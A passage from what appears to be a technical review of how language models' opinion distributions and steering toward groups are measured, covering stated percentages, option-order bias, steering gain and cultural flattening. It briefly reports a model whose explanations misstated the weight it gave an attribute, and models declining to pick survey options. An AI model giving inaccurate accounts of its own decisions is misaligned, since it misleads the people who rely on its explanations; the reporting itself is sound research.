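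Gap = (distance with a string / distance with stated percentages) − 1.

The gap for GPT-4 is 0.278/0.229 − 1, or about 21%. It was 9% for GPT-3.5, 21% for Haiku, 35% for Llama 3 and 44% for Opus. Opus stated the most accurate percentages but had the largest gap. A model that describes opinion well therefore doesn't necessarily produce answers in those proportions.

Part of the gap may come from the length of the strings, because even 30 random draws from the true human distribution would on average be 0.115 away from it. A rough calculation, not in the paper, suggests that drawing 30 answers at random from GPT-4's stated percentages would raise its distance from 0.229 to between 0.24 and 0.26. Sampling error could then explain up to about half of GPT-4's gap, but much less of Opus's.

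The gap also depends on the prompt. When the prompt named no group, Haiku's strings were more accurate than its stated percentages on the OpinionQA questions (0.372 against 0.427, where lower is better). GPT-4's two results were about equal, at 0.389 and 0.400.

These results matter for earlier benchmarks because the original OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA scores came from token probabilities. Meister and colleagues conclude that such scores systematically underestimate how well models match human opinion. That is right if the scores are meant to measure how well a model can describe opinion. But if GPT-4 puts nearly all its probability on one letter, nearly everyone who asks it for a letter will get that one, and a distance of 0.550 fairly measures how poorly its answers reflect the population. This defence of token probabilities holds only if the first token indicates the answer the model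 goes on to write.

### When the first token is not the answer

A chat model often starts its answer with "Sure" or "I believe" instead of an option letter. Suppose the first token is "Sure" with probability 0.96, "A" with 0.03 and "B" with 0.01. A researcher who rescales the two letter probabilities to sum to 1 would report 75% for A and 25% for B, although these figures come from only 4% of the model's first-token probability.

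Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often a model's most probable option letter differs from the option it chooses in its written answer. They put 414 questions from OpinionQA to six chat models from 2023, ten times each with the options in different orders. The two differed 66.2% of the time for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% for Llama 2 70B. Refusals caused part of the mismatch, since Llama 2 7B declined to answer about half the questions, while one option letter was still the most probable. The mismatch remained considerable when refusals were excluded, and even when the prompt told models to start with a single letter.

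The first token can also follow a pattern in the prompt. When the prompt included a sample answer of "C", C was Llama 2 70B's most probable letter about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly. Wang and colleagues compare only the single most likely answers, so their mismatch rates don't show how far apart the full distributions are.

Reading answers from the first token is less of a problem for models that follow the answer format. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) added typos to factual exam questions and measured how much the answers varied, with 0 meaning no change. Gemma 7B's first token and written answer disagreed on 56.8% of questions, and its variation was 0.60 by first token and 0.40 in the text. Mistral 7B's disagreed on 10.2%, and its variation was 0.32 by first token and 0.34 in the text. A researcher could therefore check the mismatch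 on a small sample before relying on first tokens.

Another remedy is to write the beginning of the reply for the model, such as "my answer is:", and read the probabilities of the next token. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) uses this to prevent errors that can occur when the first token is not an option at all, or is an ordinary word that looks like one, such as the "A" in "A possible answer could be C". The method raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 33.9% to 72.1%. But these questions have right answers, so it is good for a model to put nearly all its probability on one option. That would be an error on a question that divides people, and a fixed opening does not necessarily correct it.

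Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, tested eight elicitation methods, including a fixed opening, on two US and two German political surveys, using ten open models and 32 million simulated answers. Compared with plain first-token probabilities, the fixed opening reduced total variation distance by 0.12 and 0.20 on the German surveys but made no significant difference on the US ones.

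Stated percentages did better, with reductions of 0.22 and 0.30 on the German surveys and a small improvement on one of the US surveys. Ahnert and colleagues advise against token probabilities and describe stated percentages as consistently the best at matching distributions, but in their own results three other methods had slightly larger reductions on the 2025 German election survey.

Their design also gets variety from differences between respondents. They gave the model a description of each survey respondent and averaged the simulated answers within each group. Having the model choose just one option per respondent also worked well on the German surveys, with reductions of 0.17 and 0.29. A model that always gives the same answer for a particular person can still produce a varied population if its answers differ between people.

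### Base models and post-trained models

Training a model to follow requests appears to make it better at stating percentages but make its own answers less varied. The clearest evidence comes from *Emulate or Estimate?*, in which Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions. They used 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew survey to ask each model about Americans as a whole and six groups, such as Republicans, Protestants and people with high incomes.

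For "estimation", the model stated percentages. For "emulation", it answered each question as a survey participant in 100 separate conversations. It wrote these answers in its own words without seeing the options, and a model judge then assigned each one to an option. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 74% of a sample of 200. These are the average total variation distances:

| Model | Version | Stated percentages | 100 separate answers |
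|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | base | 0.236 | 0.263 |
| Qwen3 14B | post-trained | 0.213 | 0.458 |
| Olmo 3 7B | base | 0.278 | 0.248 |
| Olmo 3 7B | post-trained | 0.285 | 0.372 |
| Olmo 3 32B | base | 0.223 | 0.274 |
| Olmo 3 32B | post-trained | 0.185 | 0.427 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | post-trained | 0.142 | not tested |
| Even split | | 0.271 | 0.271 |

Every base model's separate answers were closer to the survey than those of its post-trained version. When the models stated percentages instead, the post-trained version was closer in two of the three pairs. Calculated from separate answers instead of a string, the gap for Olmo 3 32B is 23% for the base model and 131% for the post-trained one. The post-trained models also repeated themselves more. Their answers to a question shared 8 to 14 times as many two-word phrases as the base models' answers did, even though the researchers had set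 a high temperature to increase variety.

The base models' advantage is less impressive next to the even split. Their separate answers beat it in only 11 of 21 combinations of model and group on total variation distance, but in 20 of 21 on Wasserstein distance. Their errors therefore tended to fall on options close to the right ones.

The differences between groups are better evidence that the base models capture something about opinion, because a model that always splits its answers evenly would show no such differences. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured the distance between each pair of groups, such as Democrats and Protestants, in the survey and in the models' answers. For the base models, the rank correlation between the two sets of distances was 0.61 to 0.75, though the differences between groups were only about 70% as large as in the survey. For the post-trained models, the correlation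 was 0.35 to 0.59, and the differences were about twice as large as in the survey.

SimBench used one method for base models and another for post-trained models, and each method seems to suit the kind of model it was used on. *Emulate or Estimate?* found that base models beat post-trained ones on first-token probabilities at every size of Qwen3 from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A fair test of the effect of post-training would use the same methods for both kinds of model.

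Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that post-training narrows a model to one character, a helpful assistant, which then plays the survey participant. They acknowledge that training might instead reduce variety, and their results don't show which explanation is right. It is also unclear whether the pattern holds for the most capable models, because their developers do not release the base versions.

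### Does stating the right percentages count?

Meister and colleagues give the example of a survey in which 54.8% of people said believing in God is important for being a good and moral person and 45.2% said it is not. If a model states these percentages exactly but always answers "important" when asked for its own view, the total variation distance from the survey is 0 for its stated percentages and 0.452 for its answers.

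The second number fits the definition of distributional pluralism better, because the definition concerns how often the model gives each answer, and this model gives one answer every time. If a thousand people ask it, none of them will get the answer that 45% of the public would give. Stating the percentages is a matter of factual knowledge, and a person who can state them accurately is still not a representative sample of the public. Meister and colleagues also had people guess how various groups had answered, and their guesses had an average distance of 0.250 on two of the datasets, against 0.204 for GPT-4's stated percentages.

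The best counterargument is that the percentages are easy to turn into answers. A short program could read them and choose "important" with 54.8% probability, and Meister and colleagues recommend something like this for models with a large gap. The randomness would then come from outside the model, as it does in ordinary sampling, where the model computes token probabilities and separate software picks a token at random. On this view, it makes little difference whether the right proportions are in the token probabilities or in the text.

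A program that draws answers from the percentages a model states works only when somebody has listed the options, so it can't make the model's essays or advice more varied. It also loses the connections between a person's answers. Suppose half the population wants both higher taxes and more public spending, and the other half wants neither. A model could correctly state 50% for each policy. If the program draws the two answers separately, half of its simulated people will want one policy without the other, although nobody in the population does.

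A model that always gives the same answer is therefore not distributionally pluralistic by itself, but a system that combines it with a sampling program can be, for individual multiple-choice questions. Researchers don't always make this distinction when they publish scores. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-5 and the other models they tested only to state percentages, which they call each model's "opinion distribution". GPT-5's alignment score measures how close its percentages were to the survey results, but not whether its answers would vary between people who asked it the same questions.

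## Steering accuracy against a requested profile

To test steerable pluralism, researchers ask a model to adopt a profile, with instructions such as "answer as a Democrat" or "put privacy first". Steering accuracy measures how well the model's output matches independent evidence about that profile. Researchers use this name for three different scores, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

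### Three scores with one name

To score a model against individual people, evaluators give it a description of each survey respondent, ask it a question that person answered, and calculate the share of respondents whose answers it matches. They can also compare the distribution of the model's answers with that of a whole group, using a distance such as total variation. If the profile is a stated value, there may be no survey to compare with, so a person or a model judge rates how faithfully the answer follows the value.

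The individual and group scores reward different behaviour. Suppose 70% of a group would answer yes to a question and 30% would answer no, and the model knows only that a person belongs to the group. If it says yes with probability q, its chance of matching a randomly chosen member is

Match rate = 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,

and its total variation distance from the group is |q − 0.7|.

| The model's answers | Match rate | Total variation distance |
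|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 70% | 0.3 |
| Yes 70% of the time | 58% | 0 |
| Yes half the time | 50% | 0.2 |

The match rate rises as the model gives the majority answer more often, so training for it pushes the model towards always giving that answer and never the one held by the other 30%. Training for the smallest distance gives a model that reproduces the group's proportions exactly but is wrong about a random member 42% of the time. The majority answer is better for predicting a particular person's response, while the right proportions are better for simulating a survey, so a paper that reports a steering accuracy of 70% has to say which of the two it measured.

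In the car-free streets example, a user asks the model to put access for people with limited mobility first. A judge instead rates whether the recommendation follows from that priority, without using percentages. However, a judge may reward an answer just for mentioning the value often. A model judge may also share the stereotypes of the model it rates, and so rate an exaggerated answer as faithful. When the profile is a role or a value, Wu and Bodhwani ask for evidence suited to that kind of profile. For a value, this could be ratings from people who hold it.

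### Steering gain

To find out whether a profile helped, Wu and Bodhwani compare the model with the target group twice, once without the profile and once with it:

Steering gain = D(P₀, P_g) − D(P_s, P_g).

Here P₀ is the model's default distribution of answers, P_s is its distribution after steering, P_g is the group's distribution, and D is any of the distances described earlier. A positive gain means steering brought the model closer to the group.

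Suppose a model says yes 60% of the time by default, while 30% of the group says yes. After steering, the model says yes 5% of the time. Its total variation distance from the group falls from 0.3 to 0.25, a gain of 0.05. The model's yes rate moved 55 percentage points but ended only 5 points closer to the group's, because it far overshot the target. The steered model now caricatures a divided group as almost unanimous.

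Another model might go from 60% yes to 55%. Its gain is also 0.05, although the profile hardly changed its answers. A researcher can tell the two models apart by also reporting how far each one moved, D(P₀, P_s), which is 0.55 for the caricature and 0.05 for the other model.

The largest possible gain is the starting distance, which is 0.3 in this example. A model whose default answers are already close to a group can't gain much, so ranking models by gain favours those that started far from the group. The distance after steering should therefore appear next to the gain.

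A positive gain also doesn't prove that the model used the content of the profile. A model that always gives the same answer by default might vary its answers more when it plays any character, which could bring it closer to almost every group. One way to check is to score the answers against the wrong group. If "answer as a Republican" brings the model just as close to Democrats, the word "Republican" made no difference.

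Wu and Bodhwani recommend three more controls. The gain should persist under a reasonable rewording of the profile. Steering should not affect unrelated abilities, so a model that answers as a farmer should be as good at arithmetic as before. The test should include questions on which the groups agree. If 80% of both Democrats and Republicans support a policy, the model's answers should be about the same whichever party it is playing.

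Many benchmarks leave out questions on which groups agree, because their designers look for disagreement. Meister and colleagues, for example, took only contentious questions from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. This makes differences between groups easier to detect, but it also favours models that exaggerate those differences, since groups usually do differ on these questions.

### Flattening and caricature between countries

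When researchers steer a model towards several groups in turn, they can also check whether it keeps the differences between them. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, call it flattening when a model makes countries too similar and caricature when it makes them too different. To measure both, they first average the countries' answer distributions on each question, giving every country equal weight. Cultural divergence is the mean Jensen-Shannon divergence between each country and this average. The score, CDP, compares the model's divergence with the divergence in human answers:

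CDP = 100% × (cultural divergence in the model's answers) / (cultural divergence in human answers).

A score below 100% indicates flattening, and a score above 100% indicates caricature.

These percentages are easy to misread because the Jensen-Shannon divergence grows roughly with the square of a difference. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in another say yes, and a model predicts 55% and 45%. The model's gap between the countries is half the real one, but its CDP is about 25%. Chae and colleagues found the same pattern when they altered real survey data. Shrinking every country's deviation from the average by 20% left 62% of the divergence, and enlarging the deviations by half raised it to between 231% and 254%. The square root of CDP therefore roughly measures the size of the model's differences relative to the real ones.

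They tested four open models, with 300 simulated respondents per country. The questions were six World Values Survey items, for six countries, and a 50-item personality test, for three. The last column below is the square root of their results.

| Description of each respondent | CDP | Differences compared with real ones |
|---|---|---|
| Country only | 184% to 501% | about 1.4 to 2.2 times |
| One-line persona expanded into a profile | 44% to 99% | about 0.7 to 1.0 times |
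| Detailed profile from a fixed list of attributes | 14% to 59% | about 0.4 to 0.8 times |

The detailed profiles had the lowest Jensen-Shannon divergence from the real countries in six of the eight combinations of model and survey, but they also flattened the differences between countries most in all eight. A researcher who chose the method with the lowest divergence would usually have chosen the one that flattened these differences most.

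A distance score would hardly reflect even the complete loss of national differences, because the countries differ much less from one another than the models differ from people. If a model gave every country the human average for all the countries, its error would be only 9.3% of the tested models' median error on the World Values Survey, and 2.3% on the personality test.

The flattening may come from the profiles rather than the models. Chae and colleagues drew personality traits and beliefs from the same list for every country, so simulated Kenyans and simulated Germans held much the same mix of beliefs. They acknowledge this. The country-only prompts had the opposite weakness, since the model could rely only on what it associates with the country.

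CDP can't replace a distance measure either. With the expanded one-line personas, Gemma 3 4B had a CDP of 99% on the World Values Survey, but its average divergence from the real answers was 0.331. Qwen3.5 27B with the detailed profiles had a CDP of only 27% but a much smaller divergence of 0.085. A model could swap the answers of Germany and Kenya and still have a CDP of 100%, because the score doesn't depend on which country holds which view. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) also uses separate scores for how well a model reproduces the target group's behaviour and how distinguishable the groups remain.

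### What a profile in the prompt achieves

The most common way to steer a model is to name a group in the prompt. Meister and colleagues compared this persona steering with few-shot steering, which also shows the model how the group answered five similar questions. When writing strings of 30 answers, four of the five models came significantly closer to the group's answers with few-shot steering than with the persona alone, and GPT-3.5 was the exception. The examples also helped people guess how a group had answered.

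When given a Democrat persona, models exaggerated how keen Democrats are to read books. Averaged over 235 books and five models, simulated Democrats said they were "very unlikely" to read a book 13% of the time, compared with 33% for real Democrats, and "very likely" 25% of the time, compared with 12%. Few-shot steering greatly reduced the error. People who guessed the answers showed a milder form of the same stereotype.

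Few-shot steering may work because the five examples show how often real Democrats turn down a book, so a model can correct its answers without knowing anything else about Democrats. Meister and colleagues made copying harder by choosing examples whose answer shares differed from one another. A more direct test would compare the model's predictions with the average of the five examples. If the model can't beat that average, it has added nothing to the survey data in its prompt.

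The language of the prompt can also steer a model. Liu and colleagues compared English prompts with prompts in the language of each country's survey, for ten countries and eight languages. The table gives the alignment scores averaged over eight models.

| Prompt | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| No profile, English | 0.812 | 0.841 |
| No profile, local language | 0.837 | 0.861 |
| Persona, English | 0.836 | 0.861 |
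| Persona, local language | 0.859 | 0.877 |
| Few-shot, English | 0.860 | 0.858 |
| Few-shot, local language | 0.877 | 0.890 |

A steering gain is the difference between two of these scores, measured with the Wasserstein distance on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the language produced a gain of 0.024 for China and 0.020 for Germany, about as much as naming the country in English. Across all countries, models and types of prompt, the local language helped in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. Few-shot steering had a less consistent advantage, and in English it did slightly worse than a persona for Germany.

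Durmus and colleagues found earlier that translating questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring a model's answers closer to those of people who speak these languages. They tested only one model and used its token probabilities, while Liu and colleagues used stated percentages. The local language may therefore help a model describe a country's opinions without changing its own answers. Language is also an imprecise profile, because a prompt in Spanish does not tell the model whether to represent Argentina, Chile or Uruguay, which were three of the ten countries.

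Reward models react much less to a profile. Elle tried three ways of adding a demographic trait to the prompt: a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and a question about the trait with its answer. The paper reports "almost no statistically significant effects" of steering, but also that all three methods changed alignment significantly (p < 0.001). The effects were small, with sizes of 0.064 to 0.148. Steering also tended to make alignment worse, since most of the models ranked better without it. In a stereotype test of five reward models, steering made two more likely to favour stereotyped text and one less likely. The data come mostly from 2024, so newer reward models may behave differently.

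A reward model's sensitivity to the requested profile matters for scoring as well as for training, because evaluators can use the model to judge how well answers fit that profile. If its scores hardly change when the profile changes, they can't distinguish answers that suit the profile from those that don't. Reward models tuned to a single attribute would avoid this problem, but evaluators would need one for every attribute.

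*EVALUESTEER* (2025), a benchmark of how well reward models can be steered towards values and preferences, includes pairs of texts that contain the same ideas, one easy to read and one difficult. Such pairs help separate style from substance. If a profile specifies plain language and the reward model still scores the difficult version higher, the error is unrelated to the views in the text.

### Benchmarks with one right answer per community

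*STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He et al., 2025) tests whether models can adopt the outlook of an online community. It uses 30 pairs of contrasting Reddit communities, such as one for parents and one for people who don't want children. GPT-4o read comments from both communities, without seeing their names, and wrote sample questions and answers for each. GPT-4o also wrote 5,552 multiple-choice questions and decided how each community would answer them. The model under test sees 12 sample answers on the topic before taking the multiple-choice test. The best of the 13 models chose the expected answer about 65% of the time.

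This score treats each community as having one view. If 70% of the parents would choose one answer and 30% another, it counts the minority answer as wrong. The score therefore resembles the match rate for a typical member, and a model that represents disagreement within the community would lose points.

The expected answers also come from GPT-4o, not from the members. GPT-4o wrote the sample answers and the test questions together, from the same comments. A model may therefore score well by picking up GPT-4o's summary of a community, even if that summary is a caricature. In a check on some of the questions, the combined judgment of four people familiar with Reddit mostly agreed with GPT-4o. This makes gross errors less likely, but it doesn't show how many members hold the expected view.

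The comparison between models and people is also unclear. The abstract gives human experts' accuracy as 81%, but the description of the human check gives 0.815 as Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. On questions with two equally common answers, a kappa of 0.815 corresponds to agreement on about 91% of questions. The people also chose between two options, while the paper's example question for models has at least three. The reported gap of more than 15 percentage points between people and some of the models therefore does not compare like with like.

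*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) introduces SteerEval, a newer benchmark that covers areas such as personality and language features and arranges the requested behaviours from general to specific. Steering became steadily less effective as requests grew more specific. A single average can hide this decline, since a model may adopt a broad trait well but fail at a precise version of it. SteerEval uses synthetic preference data and tests one trait at a time in a single exchange, so it doesn't measure how models handle profiles that combine several traits.

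### The same accuracy from different decisions

A model can reach the expected answer for reasons unrelated to the profile. *Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) examines this for organisations, which may want a model to apply their own policy. The study fitted one logistic regression to an organisation's past decisions and another to a language model's decisions on the same cases. Each regression estimates how much weight each fact about a case carries. Cosine similarity compares the two sets of weights. It is 1 if they have the same pattern, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

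One study used 600 applicants from a German credit dataset, half of them good risks and half bad.

| Model | Applicants rated good | Accuracy | Similarity to the lender's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.2% | 53.5% | 0.057 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.5% | 52.5% | 0.025 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.5% | 48.8% | −0.043 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 68.0% | 48.3% | −0.033 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 50.5% | 44.2% | −0.246 |

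DeepSeek would reject nearly every applicant and GPT-5.4 mini would accept two in three, yet their accuracy differs by only about four percentage points. Weller and Barkett conclude that evaluators have to measure the decision process as well as the output. The example is weaker than it looks, because the models have similar accuracy as a result of all doing badly. All five are close to the 50% that a model would get by rejecting everybody, while the regression fitted to the lender's decisions reaches 71.5%. Simply reporting each model's approval rate would also have exposed the difference between DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 mini.

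In their other study, ten models judged 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial. Accuracy was a good guide to how closely a model's weights matched the court's, with a correlation of 0.85 between accuracy and similarity across models and prompts. When the prompt explained the court's weights, the similarity for GPT-5.4 nano rose from −0.21 to about 0.70. In the credit study, the same kind of explanation never raised the similarity above 0.21.

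The credit study also raises the question of whether a model should adopt every part of a profile. The lender's past decisions gave weight to whether an applicant was a foreign worker. After the models received the lender's policy, the average share of the weights given to the applicant's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35, but the share for foreign-worker status fell in four of the five models and stayed the same in the fifth. A steering score counts this as an error, although many people would want a model to ignore that part of the policy. Weller and Barkett can't yet tell whether the models didn't adopt this part because it was discriminatory or because they are bad at adopting policies in general.

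The models' explanations of their decisions were also unreliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 described foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases, but the attribute's share of its estimated weights was 0.15 before the model received the lender's policy and 0.03 afterwards. A judge that rated fidelity from these explanations would have been misled about how the model decides.

### Demographic labels and value profiles

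Whether a demographic label is a fair target depends on the claim made about the group. If Democrats in a survey answered 70% yes and 30% no, a model can be scored on how accurately it reproduces that split, but treating yes as "the Democratic answer" leaves out the 30% who said no. Wu and Bodhwani consider labels most defensible for defining a population and checking how well a model represents it. They advise against assuming that a group has one standard viewpoint, since its members can differ widely and a label can mean different things in different settings.

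Belonging to a group doesn't seem to help people much in describing it. Meister and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between people guessing their own group's answers and people guessing another group's. Given five examples, members had an average distance of 0.236 on the book questions, and outsiders had 0.237.

A value profile summarises an individual's judgments in a short description, such as "cares about personal freedom but accepts limits that protect children". The model then uses the description to answer new questions as that person would. Profiles can differ between members of the same political party and be similar across parties.

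Better profiles also reduce the conflict between matching individuals and matching a group. Suppose value profiles divide the earlier group into two halves. In one half 95% would say yes, and in the other 45% would, so 70% of the whole group still would. A model that answers in the right proportions for each half still has a distance of zero from the whole group, and it matches a random member 70.5% of the time, up from 58% when given only the label. Some conflict remains, because giving each half its most common answer would match 75% of members but produce an even split overall, a distance of 0.2.

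A profile can predict a person's answers well without describing anything the person values. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking whether representations inferred from people's judgments stay stable when the data change slightly, and whether they work on new questions. These representations should also predict answers better than simple demographic facts or a few of the person's earlier answers do. The new questions must differ enough from the ones used to build the profile, because otherwise the profile may already contain the answers. Another sensible check is to ask people whether they recognise themselves in their profiles.

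Value profiles need more data than labels do, because somebody has to collect each person's judgments first. Even accurate profiles can't be used to describe a country unless the people profiled represent it. Invented personas don't solve this problem, since a developer can generate thousands without learning how common their views are.

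## Answer format and prompt wording

Listing the options in a different order, or asking for a model's "view" instead of its "opinion", can change its answers, sometimes by more than real countries differ from one another. Unlike adding a profile to the prompt, these changes aren't supposed to affect the answers. An evaluator who tests only one layout and one wording can't tell how much of the score comes from the way of asking rather than the model.

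### Option order and labels

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly US government survey, to 43 models. They read the probability of each option letter and repeated the questions with the answers in different orders. If a model responds only to what the options say, every letter should come up equally often over all the orders, because every answer takes its turn behind every letter. For a question with k options, they define

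A-bias = P("A") − 1/k,

where P("A") is the model's probability of choosing "A", averaged over the orders. All the models had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and training models to follow instructions did not reduce it. On the survey's question about a person's sex, GPT-2 seemed to represent a population with far too many women in one order, and the opposite in the other.

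Answer order and answer labels are separate sources of bias. A model may favour whichever answer comes first, or the letter "A" wherever it appears. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still found a strong bias towards "A" when they moved the letter to other positions. Shuffling the answers while keeping the labels in A, B, C order cancels both effects but doesn't show which one caused the bias.

Numbers make worse answer labels than letters because they can carry meaning. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) examines models trained on different mixtures of opinionated text, using agreement scales numbered from 1 upwards. When the researchers reversed the options but kept the numbers in ascending order, the measured effect of the training usually changed direction. The models may have been following the number, which normally indicates how strong the agreement is, rather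 than the words next to it.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) compared the effects of answer format with differences between countries. They put 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the four options and switched between asking for an option's number and asking for its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the measured effect of these changes was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data. As printed, their formula halves the difference between two conditions of equal size, so the real shifts may be larger.

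The order of the options still affects newer models' answers, though often less. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) reports a weaker order bias in Gemini 3.1 Pro than in small models. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports mostly small order effects, except in GPT-5 mini. That model favoured the first-listed option by 15.8 percentage points when it restated its verdict freely, but favoured the last-listed one by 23.3 points when it had to answer yes or no. A correction estimated in one of these formats would therefore increase the bias in the other.

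*AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian leanings, reports that reversing the options has no significant effect. Models' scores in the two orders correlated at 0.93 (95% interval 0.86 to 0.97) on closed questions and 0.73 (0.52 to 0.88) on open ones, and the average score changed by only 0.03. The result for closed questions supports the claim well. The result for open questions supports it less, because many models could still change rank with a correlation of 0.73, and larger shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in the average.

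### A model with no opinion

Suppose a model has no opinion on a yes-or-no survey question and picks whichever option comes first 70% of the time. Of the people surveyed, 55% said yes and 45% said no.

| Order of the options | Model says yes | Model says no | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes first | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| No first | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Both orders averaged | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

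Averaging removes the order bias, as it should. But the model now looks well aligned, although the content of the question had no influence on its answers. Another model might say yes 65% of the time in both orders. It gets the majority right, yet its distance is 0.10, twice as large. (Averaging the two distances instead of the answers would give the empty model 0.20, so a paper has to state which it did.)

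One check is to compare the model's answers in the two orders. The total variation distance between the empty model's distributions, (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), is 0.4, while for the other model it is zero. The comparison has to use distributions because even a good model often changes its single answer between orders. The empty model picks the same answer in both orders 42% of the time, and a model that matched the survey exactly in both orders would do so only 50.5% of the time. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) cites an audit in which GPT-4o-mini was 97% consistent when the two options swapped places. Only a model that nearly always gives the same answer can be that consistent, so on a divisive question this figure would indicate poor distributional pluralism.

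Another check is to compare the averaged answers with an even split, as SimBench does. The empty model's averaged answers match an even split exactly, so it has done no better than a guess. On questions where most people agree, the distance between its answers and the survey results would also show this failure.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in real models. After they averaged over the order of the answer choices, the base models split their answers almost evenly on every question. They did so both on questions that divide people evenly, such as their sex, and on questions that nearly everyone answers the same way, such as whether they had given birth in the past year. Instruction-tuned models varied more between questions. GPT-4 came closest to the census data, but its answers were closer to the data than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

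A model that always divides its answers evenly among the options will seem to best represent whichever group is most divided. Santurkar and colleagues found that base models were closest to Americans who were on lower incomes, politically moderate, or Protestant or Catholic. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that these groups gave the most evenly spread answers within their categories. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models seemed to represent badly, gave the least evenly spread answers. The models' apparent closeness to some groups may therefore reflect how divided those groups are more than any opinions in the models.

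The census questions are an odd test of representation because they ask for facts about a person, and the prompt doesn't specify which person. A model has no sex, so an even split is a sensible answer to "What is your sex?" Stronger evidence comes from the opinion surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, where the link between even answers and apparent alignment also appeared.

Shuffling the options of a rating scale makes it hard to read, so evaluators usually reverse the scale instead. But suppose a model ignores what the options say and picks the first of four 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Averaging its answers over the original and reversed scales gives (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4), which looks like a deeply polarised public. Rotating the options so that each appears once in every position would give an even split, showing that the model has no preference among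 them.

Answering near the middle of a scale can also keep a model's error low even if the model does not distinguish between countries. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models gave nearly the same values for every country, close to the midpoint on almost every dimension. The paper therefore combines the error for each country with a measure of how far the model's answers differ from the global average.

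### Forced choices, neutral options and refusals

The Political Compass Test has 62 propositions, which Azzopardi and Moshfeghi used as essay topics. The test normally offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 studies that had given the test to language models. Ten of those studies used prompts meant to force a choice.

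Röttger and colleagues tested ten models from 2023 without the instruction that forces a choice. The most compliant model picked a single option for 75.8% of the propositions, while Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never picked one. In a sample of 100 answers that did not pick an option, 95% stressed that the model could not express an opinion, 63% gave arguments for both sides, and only 6% refused to answer.

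Under the Overton target, an answer that gives arguments for both sides may be what an evaluator wants, but the forced-choice test treats it as invalid. When forced to choose, the model gives a one-sided answer instead, and the researcher reports that side as the model's politics.

The forcing instruction also affects models differently. The GPT-3.5 models picked an option at least 80.6% of the time, while the GPT-4 models rarely did under any instruction. Llama 2 complied with plain instructions but stopped when the prompt added "or I will lose my job". Two models given the same prompt may therefore be scored on different parts of the test.

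Röttger and colleagues also tested free answers by asking GPT-3.5 and one of the Mistral models to write a blog post or an opinion piece on each of the 62 propositions. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in the written pieces, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model shifted from disagreement to agreement on any proposition. Random instability would have produced changes in both directions, so at least one of the formats seems to push answers towards agreement or disagreement, and repeating the test wouldn't remove that error. The writing prompts also demanded a clear stance, so the free answers weren't what a user would get by simply asking.

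Adding a neutral option can change the conclusion. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality, based on its choices between two outcomes. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o compare every pair of 11 countries from that study on two scales. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, it preferred some countries to others. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" every time, so all the countries tied.

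They conclude that the ranking came from the forced choice. But the neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o has no preference, because choosing the midpoint can also be a way to avoid a sensitive question. The five-point result is more relevant if a system can decline to rank people by nationality, and the four-point result is more relevant if it has to allocate something scarce.

Refusals raise the same problem as "don't know" answers in a survey. A model may match the public perfectly if the evaluator drops its refusals but poorly if the evaluator counts them as another answer. It seems best to report the refusal rate alongside the distance between the model's remaining answers and the public's.

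Refusals tend to concentrate on certain questions, which makes dropping them riskier. In a test of 12 models on ten questions from international values surveys, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, found that Llama 3.1 8B refused under every prompt to say whether homosexuality and abortion were justifiable. An average over its other eight answers would omit two of the most divisive subjects. Nguyen and Ahmad instead left the model off their cultural map, which is more honest but limits the comparison to models that answer.

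### The same questions in three formats

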